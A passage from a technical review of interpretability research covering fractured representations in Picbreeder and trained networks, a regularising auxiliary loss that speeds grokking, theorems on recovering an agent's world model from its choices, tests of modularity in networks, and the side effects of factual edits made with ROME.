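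Fracture would hinder some interpretability methods more than others. Both networks produce the skull, so a probe on the last layer could recover it from either. But a probe may find one piece of a concept and miss the others. If a Sokoban agent has unrelated mechanisms for boxes stuck in different corners, a probe fitted to boxes in the top left may fail in the bottom right. Someone using it to check a plan for side effects would then miss the stuck box, so the probe needs testing in situations unlike the ones used to fit it. Interventions have a similar problem, because changing one piece leaves the rest in place. Reverse-engineering would be affected most, because each piece would need its own explanation.

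### Why the route to a solution might matter

Kumar and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the order in which the networks acquired their regularities. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, before anything like a face. A face with eyes and a mouth came next, and the skull inherited both the symmetry and the face. Gradient descent trained a network directly on the finished skull, and that network learned the two sides in parallel.

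They suggest that language models face the same problem on a larger scale. Because a model trains on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, it needs some arithmetic for calculus before its general arithmetic is good enough to use. It may therefore develop a separate, makeshift version of arithmetic for calculus.

Gradient descent may not be the main cause of fracture. In an earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley, the evolutionary algorithm behind Picbreeder had to reproduce Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets, with no people choosing. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, which hints at fracture and suggests that the fixed target matters more than the algorithm. But Picbreeder also differs from ordinary training because people did the selecting, and they may have favoured pictures that were easy to vary. Researchers could separate these factors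 by rerunning the site under different conditions. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a version in which vision-language models replace the human visitors, but it aimed to recreate the original site's conditions, not the quality of its networks.

### From one picture to a large model

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they extend their argument from these networks to language models by analogy. The single picture stands for everything a large model can do, and each pixel stands for one question and answer. The analogy is weakest on the amount and variety of data, because the skull network was trained on every pixel of just one skull. A network that had to draw thousands of skulls might do better by learning once that skulls are symmetric. Kumar and colleagues call this possibility holistic unification and leave testing it to future work.

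In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted three pictures in one network, and the disorder got worse. But the pictures were unrelated and had little in common to unify, so this is weak evidence about what would happen if one network were trained on thousands of skull pictures.

Their main experiments show that gradient descent can produce a more orderly network for a single picture. They kept the pattern of connections from an evolved network, randomised the remaining weights and retrained it, and many of the neuron pictures came out symmetric. They also started from densely connected networks and repeatedly deleted one of each pair of neurons in the same layer with nearly identical pictures, then retrained. In one case this reduced 5,477 weights to 343 and left a clearer structure. Three standard pruning methods produced no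 comparable order with the same number of weights. The best number of layers differed between pictures, and the order declined quickly with more or fewer layers.

To score a network, Do and colleagues changed each non-zero weight slightly and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed the same subject, such as a skull. The score is the share of weights that could be changed without losing the subject. The standard pruning methods scored zero on the skull, the butterfly and the apple, while their own method scored above zero on all three. The measure is crude, because it also counts weights that hardly affect the picture. They also argue mathematically that orderly solutions become a smaller share of all accurate solutions as layers get wider, so scale alone would tend to produce fracture. But they recognise that the number of solutions of each kind doesn't determine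 which ones training will find.

For large models, Kumar and colleagues mostly use inconsistent behaviour as evidence. GPT-3 correctly answered 9 in all three trials when asked for the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but answered 10 in all three when asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh items in a list of numbers but not in a list of words. It could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. In each pair, the model has the skill but fails to apply it to a similar case, as one would expect if it had learned separate procedures.

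These examples are suggestive, but other explanations fit them too. GPT-3 might have had a single procedure for addition and made its mistake earlier, when deciding what to count. In the word-replacement task, the instruction also conflicts with the model's tendency to write grammatical sentences, which Kumar and colleagues interpret as a sign of entanglement. GPT-4 got the counting question right, and they acknowledge that it may have unified its arithmetic or may just have covered more cases. The skull example shows that a network can behave flawlessly even when its knowledge is fractured, so better answers cannot count against the hypothesis, and testing it requires examining the model's internals.

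Proponents of this view cite some studies that examined the inside of networks. One found that a network trained on moves in the board game Othello updated its record of the board through many narrow rules, each for a particular set of squares. Another found that the language model Claude relied partly on a rough estimate to add 36 and 59. The Othello rules are good evidence of fracture, but the rough estimate is more ambiguous because it could be one step in a sensible method that works out the exact digits separately.

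*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tests this more directly. For each fact and task, such as answering a multiple-choice question or verifying a statement, the researchers trained a mask to pick out the parameters that encode the fact for that task. They then measured how strongly the encodings for different tasks were tied together. The paper calls this measure entanglement, but here a high score would indicate unity, because it would mean that different uses of the same fact are connected. For facts about the language of a country, the scores were low, ranging from 0.06 to 0.30, which suggests that the model keeps partly separate copies of a fact for separate tasks.

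Other findings suggest that trained networks are more orderly than this view implies. Sheppard and colleagues note that several teams have found smooth, regular shapes in the activations that language models use for counting, days of the week and colours. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues argue that relatively few individual neurons carry out a given computation, which would be surprising if every computation were spread across the network. Nick Cammarata takes the opposite position to Kumar and colleagues in *Neural networks are already clean*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire in 2026. Sheppard and colleagues summarise him as suggesting that networks are easier to understand than researchers had thought, and reply that a readable representation is not necessarily a good one.

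They also suggest that both sets of findings could be true if a model has unified knowledge of topics that its training data covers well and fractured knowledge of topics that appear rarely. In that case, side effects would be a hard case for interpretability, because many are unusual consequences of unusual actions, and an agent may have seen few examples in training.

### Training a network towards regular representations

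If fracture arises because the training objective ignores how a network stores its knowledge, one remedy is to change the objective. Sheppard and colleagues do this with what they call a unified factored organizer. It is a second network that trains alongside the main one and tries to compress its activations. The main network then has to minimise

L = L<sub>task</sub> + λ · L<sub>aux</sub>,

where L<sub>task</sub> is the error on the task, L<sub>aux</sub> is the organizer's average squared error in rebuilding the activations, and λ sets the balance between them. In most of the experiments the organizer has to squeeze each set of activations into just two numbers before rebuilding it. Regular patterns survive this much better than irregular ones, so the main network can reduce L<sub>aux</sub> by making its activations more regular. It cannot do so by making them smaller, because the method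 first rescales them to a standard size.

The organizer could also learn to rebuild the irregular patterns, which would defeat its purpose. To prevent this, Sheppard and colleagues update it only on the activations it already rebuilds best, often just a tenth of them. Training then pushes the main network to fix the rest.

They first tried the method on the Picbreeder butterfly. Without an organizer, gradient descent produced the familiar irregular patterns. Adding one made many more of the neuron pictures symmetric and the butterfly's main shape easier to see, though the network drew its small body slightly less accurately. Results varied with the random starting weights, and in some runs the network failed to draw the butterfly properly. In one version, many neurons had nearly the same picture, so regular pictures don't guarantee that a network stores each concept only once. Weight sweeps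 would test this more directly, but the paper reports none for these networks.

The second experiment used division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. For example, 3 / 2 = 50, because 2 × 50 = 100, which wraps around to 3. A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems. Networks often learn the training problems in such a task quickly but fail on the rest for a long time, until their accuracy on those rises steeply. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. In one typical run, the transformer fitted the training problems in under 1,000 steps and took about 79,000 to solve the rest.

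Sheppard and colleagues ran each setup eight times and counted the steps until the transformer solved at least 99% of the unseen problems. They applied the organizer either to neurons or to attention weights, which determine how much the transformer draws on each position in its input. They also compared training with and without weight decay, a common technique that keeps pulling the model's parameters towards zero and is known to speed up grokking.

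| What the organizer compressed | Median steps with weight decay (successful runs) | Median steps without weight decay (successful runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no organizer) | 98,000 (8 of 8) | 1,255,000 (8 of 8) |
| One neuron across many problems | 48,000 (7 of 8) | No median (1 of 8) |
| One attention weight across many problems | 8,000 (8 of 8) | 11,000 (6 of 8) |
| A layer's neurons on one problem | 31,000 (8 of 8) | 66,000 (8 of 8) |
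| A layer's attention weights on one problem | 13,000 (8 of 8) | 16,000 (8 of 8) |

The best organizer made grokking about 12 times faster with weight decay and 114 times faster without it, although two of the eight runs without weight decay did not grok within 4 million steps. Part of the benefit doesn't depend on the organizer learning anything, and seems to come from the narrow bottleneck itself. When Sheppard and colleagues froze an organizer at its random starting weights and applied it to a layer's attention weights, the transformer still grokked about three times faster than with weight decay alone.

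Kumar and colleagues suggested that good representations might require an open-ended search like Picbreeder's. The runs with an organizer show that gradient descent can produce much more regular representations when the objective rewards regularity. Even with no weight decay, all eight runs without an organizer eventually solved the unseen problems, which is hard to do with a patchwork of memorised answers. So ordinary training can find a general solution, at least on a small and perfectly regular task. The skull network trained for 100,000 steps, less than a tenth of what the plain transformer needed, and nobody knows whether it would have become more orderly with more training.

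None of this has yet been applied to agents or large models. The version of the organizer that follows one neuron or attention weight across many problems needs a slot for every possible input, which is impossible for anything like a language model. The version that works on a whole layer is easier to scale up. An agent trained only for performance would have no organizer, so the hypothesis remains a concern for such agents. If developers trained an agent with an organizer, another network could compress its activations more easily, but those activations would not necessarily correspond to concepts that people recognise.

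## The view that an agent's knowledge can be read from its behaviour

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's knowledge of its environment's dynamics can be recovered from its choices alone, provided the agent reliably achieves a wide range of multi-step goals. The proof makes no assumptions about the agent's architecture or training, so the result holds however complicated the network is inside.

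### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent must always see the full state, the rules must never change, and the agent must be able to reach every other state from any state. Sokoban fails the last condition because a box pushed into a corner stays there. The proof needs this condition because the agent has to be able to try the same action from the same state many times, which an irreversible change would prevent. Breaking a vase is also irreversible, so the theorem doesn't directly cover side effects of that kind.

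The agent must also accept goals. The simplest goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal consists of several simple goals in a fixed order, and its depth, n, is the number of these sub-goals. An either-or goal offers a choice of sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or tell an engineer about it. If the repair is difficult and an engineer is easy to find, a competent robot will go to the engineer.

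No real agent is perfect, so the theorem allows a failure rate, δ, measured against the best possible policy:

P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(the best possible agent succeeds).

If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 achieves it at least 60% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth n, although the proof uses only a small set of them. It also assumes that the agent always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.

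### Inferring a probability from one action

Suppose a robot has to push a sticky door, and a researcher wants to know how likely the door is to open. The researcher gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. The robot first beeps or flashes its light, then pushes the door ten times, returning to the closed door after each push. It meets the goal if it beeped and the door opens at most k times, or if it flashed its light and the door opens more than k times.

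The robot has no control over how often the door opens, so its only decision is whether to beep or flash. If the door opens 30% of the time, the chance of at most two openings in ten is 38% and the chance of more than two is 62%, so the best possible robot flashes for k = 2. For k = 3 the chances are 65% and 35%, so it beeps. The researcher starts at k = 0 and raises k until the robot switches from flashing to beeping, which here happens at k = 3 and gives an estimate of 3/10, or 30%. The researcher needs only the robot's first action each time, and the robot never has to push the door.

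An imperfect robot may switch at the wrong point, but only where the two chances are fairly close. With δ = 0.4, the robot could already beep at k = 2, because 38% is more than 60% of 62%. It could not beep at k = 1, where the chances are 15% and 85%, and it could not still be flashing at k = 3. The estimate would therefore be 0.2 or 0.3.

The researcher repeats this for every combination of state, action and outcome to recover the full dynamics. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations. But a Sokoban level with 40 free squares has about 3.3 million ways to place the agent and four boxes, so measuring every transition would be impractical even if the theorem applied. Richens and colleagues leave more scalable algorithms to future work. A researcher could measure only the transitions that matter, but would have to know in advance which those are.

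### How accurate the recovered dynamics are

Let P be the true probability of a transition and P̂ the estimate. The theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one for returning to the state and taking the action and one for the outcome. The first action, the beep or the flash, uses one more. A depth of 51 therefore allows 25 attempts. For a perfect agent and a transition of probability 0.5, the bound at that depth is √(0.5/50) = 0.10, so the estimate must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The same calculation for other cases gives:

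| True probability | Largest error at depth 51 | At depth 201 | At depth 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.022 |
| 0.1 | 0.060 | 0.030 | 0.013 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.004 |

In the bottom row, the error at depth 51 can be twice the probability itself. An outcome with a 1% chance per attempt has a 78% chance of never happening in 25 attempts. A perfect agent therefore prefers "at most 0 times" from the start, and the algorithm returns an estimate of zero, as it would for an impossible outcome. An agent that had never learned of the outcome could make the same choices on these goals.

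Estimating the probability of a rare outcome accurately requires great depth. A depth of 201 is enough to measure a probability of 0.5 to within a tenth of its value, but a probability of 0.01 requires a depth of about 19,800. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with a limited depth or a failure rate above zero may not have to learn some rare transitions. This is a serious gap if one of those transitions is a side effect of a plan.

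Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. Raising δ from 0 to 0.75 doubles the error bound, but raising the depth from 51 to 201 halves it. For any fixed failure rate below 1, the error shrinks towards zero as the depth grows. So if an agent often fails at very long tasks but stays within a fixed margin of the best possible agent, its policy must contain very accurate dynamics.

### Agents that need much less

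Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the next step needs no such model. For example, an agent that has two switches and wants a lamp to be on at the next moment only has to know which switch is more likely to work. If both are equally likely to work, either choice is optimal, whether they work 90% of the time or 10%.

The proof extends this to any environment. If every action in a world has the same effect, any choice a short-sighted agent makes is perfect, whatever the transition probabilities are. Its choices are therefore compatible with all possible probabilities, and no algorithm could use them to narrow down even one. Longer goals can provide this information because they let the researcher compare an outcome with a number of attempts, which works as a scale, while one-step goals only let the researcher compare actions with each other.

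Many agents fall between these two cases. The Sokoban agents plan ahead, but they pursue one fixed reward and cannot take other goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much such a policy can reveal. They consider an observer who starts with no idea of the dynamics and treats all possible environments as equally likely. Learning the best policy for one reward then provides exactly

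n · log₂ m bits

of information, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. The reason is that there are mⁿ possible policies, one for each way of assigning an action to every state, and each is the best one in an equal share of the possible environments. Any reward will do, provided it isn't the same in every state.

For 20 states and 5 actions, the formula gives about 46 bits. Such an environment's dynamics consist of 1,900 independent probabilities, so 46 bits leave nearly all of the dynamics undetermined, and an agent could succeed at one task with poor internal dynamics. Harwood and colleagues also find the goals in the original theorem unnatural, since few people would ask an agent to make a door open more than three times in ten. But a researcher who can set the goals doesn't need them to be natural. The main difficulty is that an agent trained on ordinary tasks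 may be bad at such strange ones.

### The algorithm in practice

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the algorithm, which uses choices between runs of identical results. The sticky door opens on 30% of tries, so one opening is more likely than four failures in a row (24%) but less likely than three (34%). Only an opening probability between about 28% and 32% would produce both preferences.

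The researchers used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. The agents learned from random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps. For each length, the researchers trained ten agents on different walks and averaged the results.

Every agent had a failure rate of 1 on some goals, meaning that it had no chance of achieving them even though the best possible agent could. The theorem guarantees nothing about such agents, but the algorithm still worked. For each agent, the researchers found the greatest goal depth at which its average failure rate stayed within 4%. The algorithm recovered more accurate dynamics from agents that could handle deeper goals, and the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the bound.

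The depth of the questions mattered less than the agent's experience. At depth 10, the average error was 0.171 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.066 for those with 10,000. At depth 100, it was 0.156 and 0.032, and increasing the depth to 600 changed these figures by only 0.001. A likely reason is that agents with 500 steps had tried each action in each state only about five times, so their own knowledge was poor. Deeper questions could only measure that knowledge more precisely.

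This was a favourable test because the agents were model-based. Each built an explicit model from its random walk and planned with it, and the algorithm had no access to that model. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can recover a model from an agent that has one and plans well with it. The experiment did not include a neural network with no built-in predictor, which would be a harder test.

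### Whether real agents meet the conditions

The theorem needs a single failure rate that holds for every goal up to depth n, and high accuracy requires a large n. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that choose their actions from only the current state and the goal, with no memory of earlier steps. It shows that any such agent, unless it is perfect, will exceed any failure rate below 1 on some goal if the goals can be deep enough. Small weaknesses add up over a long task. If an agent is 1% less likely than the best possible agent to complete each step, it has 37% of the best agent's chance of completing 100 steps and less than 1% of its chance of completing 500.

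Lu and colleagues therefore give a separate guarantee for each transition. The agent needs to do well only on goals whose difficulty depends on that transition, and can do arbitrarily badly on others. They also prove a tighter bound for agents with a low failure rate. In one comparison at depth 100, it lowers the maximum error from about 5.3% to 0.67%.

But the procedure requires the true probability, or a very good estimate of it, to determine whether a transition qualifies. A researcher can therefore use it to check whether an agent has learned some part of a world that the researcher already understands, but not to guarantee the accuracy of anything the agent has learned that the researcher doesn't know.

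Such a check can still be useful, as Lu and colleagues found in a maze with 625 states. They placed a key and a door where the agent's transitions had passed the check, and a pen and paper where the transitions had failed it. The agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When its task was to write on the paper, it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops.

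### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem in three ways, one of which strengthens it. The goal "at most three openings in ten" covers 176 different sequences of results, and the number grows exponentially with the number of attempts. But Cifuentes proves that an agent only needs to be good at goals with two alternatives, like the runs of openings and failures in the experiment. For an agent that doesn't choose at random and has a failure rate below one half, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

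The second extension covers agents that choose at random, but its guarantee is weaker. An agent that always tossed a coin to choose between beeping and flashing would pick the better branch half the time. Its failure rate could never exceed one half, but a researcher could learn nothing about the door from its choices. The extended theorem therefore requires δ to be below one half. The researcher also needs to know the probability of each first action, and looks for the point where beeping becomes more likely than flashing.

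With N attempts, the bound for random policies is

√(2P(1 − P)L / N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ).

For a perfect agent and 25 attempts, this is about 0.18 when P = 0.5, compared with 0.10 in the original theorem. When P = 0.01, it is about 0.08, or eight times P. L also grows without limit as δ approaches one half.

The third extension is to agents that cannot see the full state. Surprisingly, the result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals have no time limit. An agent that wanders at random will eventually return to the door and push it, as often as necessary, without ever knowing its own location. It only has to choose correctly between beeping and flashing at the start, which requires knowing how likely the door is to open.

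Cifuentes points out that this depends on phrasing the goals in terms of the true state, so that the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent can see, it might not need to know the true dynamics. In a world where everything looks the same, for example, the best policy would be the same whatever the transition probabilities were. A penalty for taking too long could also make the result false, since wandering at random would no longer be good enough. Real agents usually have limited sight and limited time, so this extension applies to them less than its title suggests.

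### What the choices leave open

The theorem shows that the policy contains the information, but not where in the network it is or whether the agent uses it to plan. If an agent consisted of an enormous table with the right first action for every goal, the algorithm would recover the dynamics from its choices, even though nothing inside it made any predictions. Such a table would be far too large for a complicated world, so a real network would need a more compact way to store the information. This might be a simulator of the kind Ruthenis expects, or a large number of separate rules.

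The theorem also concerns the true dynamics, not the agent's beliefs about them, because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment. Richens and colleagues note that one could instead assume that the agent does well by the standards of its own model. The same algorithm would then return that model, including its mistakes. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, which is what the original theorem was meant to prove.

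Even perfect knowledge of the transition probabilities leaves some questions about causes unanswered. Suppose a warning light and an alarm always come on at the same moment. The probabilities are the same whether the light triggers the alarm or the alarm triggers the light, so an agent can achieve every goal in that environment without knowing which triggers the other. If someone disconnected the light, the agent would need to know this to predict whether the alarm would still sound.

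*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives a medical example of this problem. An AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects, and it correctly predicts the results of both treatments in its usual patients. It must then treat patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds at a fixed level. In one possible internal model, the first treatment would now succeed 20% of the time and the second 80%. In another, the first would succeed 80% of the time and the second 40%. The two models agree on everything observed so far, so the system's past behaviour cannot show which treatment it will choose.

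The same problem applies to what a system believes about the consequences of its own decisions. Bellot and colleagues ask whether a system believes a decision would have turned out differently for someone from another group, which is one definition of unfairness. They prove that behaviour cannot answer this, because any observed behaviour is compatible with the system believing its decisions are perfectly fair. Behaviour does narrow the system's possible beliefs about harm, which they define as leaving someone worse off than a default decision would have, but only to a range. For example, two treatments might each cure 60% of patients, and they might cure the same people or partly different ones. If they cure partly different people and one treatment is the default, choosing the other harms those whom only the default would have cured.

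Bad planning can also look like bad knowledge. If a delivery robot always avoids a bridge, it may wrongly expect the bridge to be closed, or it may know the bridge is open but choose routes badly. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent performs badly, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would be competent. They therefore make no claims about transitions where the agent fails their check.

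Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method can underestimate what an agent knows. An agent may have learned accurate dynamics but plan too badly to meet the theorem's conditions, and the algorithm might then fail to recover those dynamics. They add that a method such as probing may still succeed.

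## Whether networks are modular: single neurons, subspaces and edits

An agent's choices reveal only part of what it knows, so researchers may also have to look inside its network. This would be easier if each kind of knowledge were stored in a separate part of the network. The argument that planning needs one pooled store suggests an orderly layout, while the Picbreeder comparison suggests an entangled one. Whether a network counts as modular also depends on what we call a part and how we test whether two parts are separate.

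Saha and colleagues use double dissociation, which requires that disabling either of two parts harms only that part's own function. Showing this for one part is not enough. If a brain injury harms a patient's arithmetic but not their speech, both abilities may still depend on the same tissue, with arithmetic being more fragile. A second patient with impaired speech but intact arithmetic makes that explanation much less likely.

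### What counts as a part

At the strictest level of modularity, a part is a set of neurons. A looser level allows a rotation of the space of activations, so a part is a set of the rotated axes. The loosest level allows any reversible linear map that does not stretch the space too unevenly, so the axes need not be at right angles. Functions that are separate at a stricter level are also separate at the looser ones.

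Two neurons are enough to show the difference. Take the earlier pair, n₁ = p + q and n₂ = p − q, where p is 1 for a box and q is 1 for a target. A box on a target gives the activations (2, 0), and deleting the first neuron turns these into (0, 0), the activations of an empty floor square. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

z₁ = (n₁ + n₂)/√2 = √2·p and z₂ = (n₂ − n₁)/√2 = −√2·q.

Setting z₁ to zero and rotating back gives (1, −1), the activations of a target with no box. Setting z₂ to zero instead gives (1, 1), the activations of a box on ordinary floor, so the rotation separates the two facts.

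Separating two facts sometimes requires a linear map that isn't a rotation. Suppose the neurons compute n₁ = p + q and n₂ = q, so that a box moves the activations along (1, 0) and a target moves them along (1, 1). No rotation separates the two facts completely, because these directions are 45 degrees apart and a rotation's axes are always at right angles. The linear map z₁ = n₁ − n₂, z₂ = n₂ does separate them, because z₁ is p and z₂ is q.

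### Eleven tasks in one network

Saha and colleagues applied the test to recurrent networks, which carry their activations forward from one time step to the next. Each network had 256 neurons and learned 11 short tasks from neuroscience. In one task, Anti, the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In another, DM1, it must report which of two stimuli is stronger. These two tasks have no computation in common, so they are a good pair for testing whether a network has separate parts.

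At each level, the researchers searched for one subspace that was enough to perform Anti and another that was enough to perform DM1, leaving a remainder for everything else. They then ran the network on new trials with one of the subspaces set to zero at every time step. Their score is

(smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy) − (larger of the two unintended drops),

or zero if this is negative.

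For example, another set of networks saw motion and colour at once and had to report whichever one a signal indicated. Before any subspace was removed, they were 87.2% accurate on both motion and colour. Removing the motion subspace cut accuracy to 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on colour. Removing the colour subspace cut it to 55.8% on colour and 84.6% on motion. The smaller intended drop is 31.4 points and the larger unintended drop is 3.6, so the score, which is the difference between them, is about 0.28. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on this task, so even a perfect separation would score about 0.37.

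For Anti and DM1, the scores depended on the kind of neuron. A softplus neuron's output is always positive and can be close to zero, so the neuron can be nearly silent during a task. A tanh neuron's output ranges from −1 to 1.

| Level | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces after a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

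Someone who examined only single neurons would conclude that the tanh networks are not modular. A more thorough search for the best sets of neurons raised their score only to 0.08. In the motion and colour networks, which also used tanh, even rotations scored close to zero, and only a general linear map separated the functions. (A rotation is one kind of linear map, so the slight fall from 0.73 to 0.70 in the softplus column must come from the search rather than the networks.)

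A linear map with this much freedom might create a separation that the network doesn't have. To check, the researchers tried random maps that stretched the motion and colour networks' activations as unevenly as the fitted maps did. The random maps scored 0.001 on average, compared with 0.26 for the fitted maps. Maps fitted to shuffled answers scored 0.01.

How well two tasks separate also depends on how much computation they share. DM1 has a variant with a delay between the stimuli, and another in which a cue indicates which stimuli to attend to. When the researchers tried to separate DM1 from either variant, the best score in any network was 0.05. The same network can therefore be modular for one pair of tasks and not for another. An agent probably uses much the same computation to predict what a push does to the box it is trying to move and to a box that is irrelevant to its goal. If so,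 its knowledge of side effects would not have a subspace of its own.

A successful probe doesn't prove that a network uses the information the probe finds. In the motion and colour networks, the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion accounted for 77% of the variation, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The score for separating the two functions levelled off only when each subspace had 15 to 20 dimensions.

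Like a probe, the method can find only what someone thought to look for, because it needs examples of both functions in advance.

### Larger models

For vision and language models, Saha and colleagues mostly measured retrieval instead of damage. In language models, they looked for one subspace for a sentence's grammar and another for its meaning, then checked whether the sentence's nearest neighbours in each subspace shared its grammar or its meaning. In GPT-2 XL, sets of neurons showed no separation. After a general linear map, the grammar subspace was about 18 times as good as the meaning subspace at finding the sentence with matching grammar. Content and artistic style separated similarly in most of the image models, but hardly at all in the ResNet family.

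Retrieval shows that the information is sorted into different subspaces, but not that the model uses them separately, because nobody removed the grammar subspace to see whether the model began to write ungrammatical sentences.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) disabled parts of large language models and found modules at the level of single neurons. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated a neuron's importance by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two problems by how sensitive the answer was to that neuron.

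For each task, one study replaced the activations of the most important 0.1% of neurons with their values from an altered version of the problem, then tested the model on the other tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Disabling language neurons produced the clearest separation, lowering accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% elsewhere.

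This is compatible with the result for GPT-2 XL, because Han and colleagues put grammar and word meaning in the same domain and so were not looking for a separation between them. Broad abilities may have largely separate neurons while finer distinctions exist only in subspaces. The modules Han and colleagues found are also loose, because two tasks in the same domain shared only 12.9% of their most important neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

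They suggest that ordinary training favours such modules because they reduce interference. If the same neurons did arithmetic and social reasoning, each update that improved one would tend to damage the other. This is a reason to think that success at tasks creates some pressure towards order, at least for a model with many different tasks. But the argument is about abilities, and a model could have separate neurons for physical reasoning and still store what it knows about glass in several unconnected pieces.

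### How a factual edit works

Editing a single fact tests for modularity on a much smaller scale. The edit will change unrelated facts if the model's knowledge is entangled, and it will leave some of the fact's consequences unchanged if that knowledge is fractured.

The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first located where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. They gave it sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the name, which usually stopped the model from answering "Seattle". They then restored the original activations at one place at a time. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one set of activations in a middle layer, at the end of the name, recovered up to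 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward part of the layer, which processes each word separately.

ROME treats one weight matrix W in that part as a memory. The activations at the end of "Space Needle" are a key, k\*, and multiplying them by W gives a value, which carries what the model recalls about the Space Needle. To move the building to Paris, ROME searches for a new value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris" but leaves its general idea of what the Space Needle is unchanged. It then changes W so that k\* produces v\*, while disturbing the other memories as little as possible. After the edit, any other key k produces

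Wk + s(k) · (v\* − Wk\*),

where s(k) measures how much k overlaps with k\*. It is 1 for the Space Needle itself and 0 for a subject with no overlap. A subject with an overlap of 0.1 receives a tenth of the change.

The formula suggests that, among other subjects, those with similar keys should change most. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) likewise traces unwanted changes to closeness in a model's internal space. Other facts about the same subject are at even greater risk. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the key at the end of "The Space Needle" is the same whether the rest of the sentence is about the building's city, height or architect. The new value therefore has to preserve all the other facts as well as carry the new one.

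### What edits miss and what they disturb

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on thousands of false facts. After almost every edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and it did so for 96.4% of rephrased questions. For similar subjects whose old answer was still correct, the model gave that answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing and 40.4% after ordinary retraining on the new fact. When they changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, two other editing methods also made the model describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a medical scientist, but ROME did not.

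These results are weaker evidence of neatly separate facts than they seem. Meng and colleagues note that ROME's edits, including the one that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, work in one direction only. Changing the landmark the model names after "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" takes a second edit.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested the consequences of editing more widely in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. One of their edits gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. They counted only successful edits, and only questions whose underlying facts the model knew beforehand. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from GPT-2 XL after editing with ROME and with MEND, a method that trains a separate network to calculate the change.

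| What should be true after the edit | ROME | MEND |
|---|---|---|
| Prince's mother is the same as before | 37.6 | 34.4 |
| Nicholas also has Prince as a sibling | 26.5 | 39.1 |
| The profession of Prince's sibling can be Nicholas's | 37.9 | 17.0 |
| The founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) has Nicholas as a sibling | 37.7 | 13.6 |

The top row measures spill-over. More than 60% of the answers about unrelated properties of the edited subject were wrong, even though the model had known them. Facts about other subjects survived ROME's edits much better in the earlier test, as the formula would suggest. But that test was also easier, because the model only had to prefer one of two answers. The other rows measure missing consequences. Edits nearly always carried over to questions that used another name for the same person, such as Prince Roger Nelson, with accuracy of at least 86.8% in every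 setting.

Many of ROME's failures on GPT-2 XL came from edits that damaged the model's knowledge. When Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of these failures, the model had kept its old answer in only 27%. It abstained in 31% and gave a new wrong answer or unrelated text in 42%. The failures therefore don't show that the model stores each of these facts separately.

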